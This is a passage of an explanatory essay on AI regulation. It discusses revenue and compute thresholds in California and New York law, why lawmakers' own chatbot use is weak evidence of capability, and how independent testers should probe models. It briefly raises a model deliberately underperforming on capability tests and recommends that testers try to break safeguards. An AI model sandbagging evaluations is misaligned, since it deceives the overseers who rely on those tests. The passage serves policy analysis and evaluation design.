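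California and New York already combine the two approaches, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a revenue threshold can exclude a dangerous developer. A new company could raise $10 billion from investors, train a frontier model and have no sales. It would have to publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A threshold based on research spending would cover this company, but it would also cover a large firm that spends heavily on harmless AI. And any threshold based on size will exclude a small team that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

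Even where these laws apply, they don't set a safety margin. California lets each large developer define the capability thresholds that trigger its safeguards. A developer can therefore comply while leaving a narrow margin, provided it publishes a plan and follows it.

But the law doesn't let a developer dismiss a risk simply because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the danger from information that is already public, unless the only other source is another foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind this law covers). Several companies allow that kind of reasoning in their own safety policies.

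Some harms require more capable models than others, so no single kind of rule covers them all. Rules for frontier models and the companies that build them are better suited to weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, while rules about products and their uses are better suited to scams and emotional dependence. Ordinary users see little difference between models, which is a good reason not to rely on frontier rules for scams and emotional dependence, but it isn't a reason to drop those rules for the other harms.

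### Why lawmakers' own chats are weak evidence

Many lawmakers naturally judge AI by their own experience with a chatbot, but those who asked for a speech or a summary of a bill have tested only easy tasks, possibly on an older or free model. In the earlier example, 5% of a person's tasks are hard. If the stronger model succeeds wherever the weaker one does, the two models' results would differ on only about 3% of that person's requests. A legislator who tried ten requests from the same mix on both models would have a 74% chance of seeing no difference. If all ten requests were hard, that chance would be 0.6%.

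Developers also deliberately block access to a model's most dangerous abilities in the public version. If a legislator asks a forbidden question and the model refuses, the legislator learns that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do without it or for someone skilled at getting around it.

Trying a chatbot can also make lawmakers too worried. A model may answer a question about laboratory work fluently and confidently when an expert would recognize the answer as useless. Company demonstrations are no more reliable, since a developer can choose the examples that suit its case.

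Tests by independent specialists would be much better evidence. To test for serious misuse, the specialists need hard tasks from the relevant field, a version of the model without the usual refusals, and many attempts. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. It therefore takes about 30 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 10%, and about 300 to rule out 1%. These figures assume that the testers got the model's best performance and that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

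The medical and laboratory trials suggest that a model that passes a hard test on its own may still be of little help to a novice. Governments could fund randomized trials in which people attempt safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, some with the model and some without it. Testers should also try to break the safeguards, because a capability test alone can't measure how wide the safety margin is.

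For harms that require only everyday fluency from a model, lawmakers would learn more from fraud reports, data on how many people use a product and for how long, and persuasion experiments with cheap, widely available models.

Capability tests can't fully replace compute thresholds, because nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can tell before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes of the EU rule. California's reviewers also have to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. Developers can therefore use a compute threshold to learn early that they have to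 prepare for tests, and the safeguards a model needs can then depend on the results.
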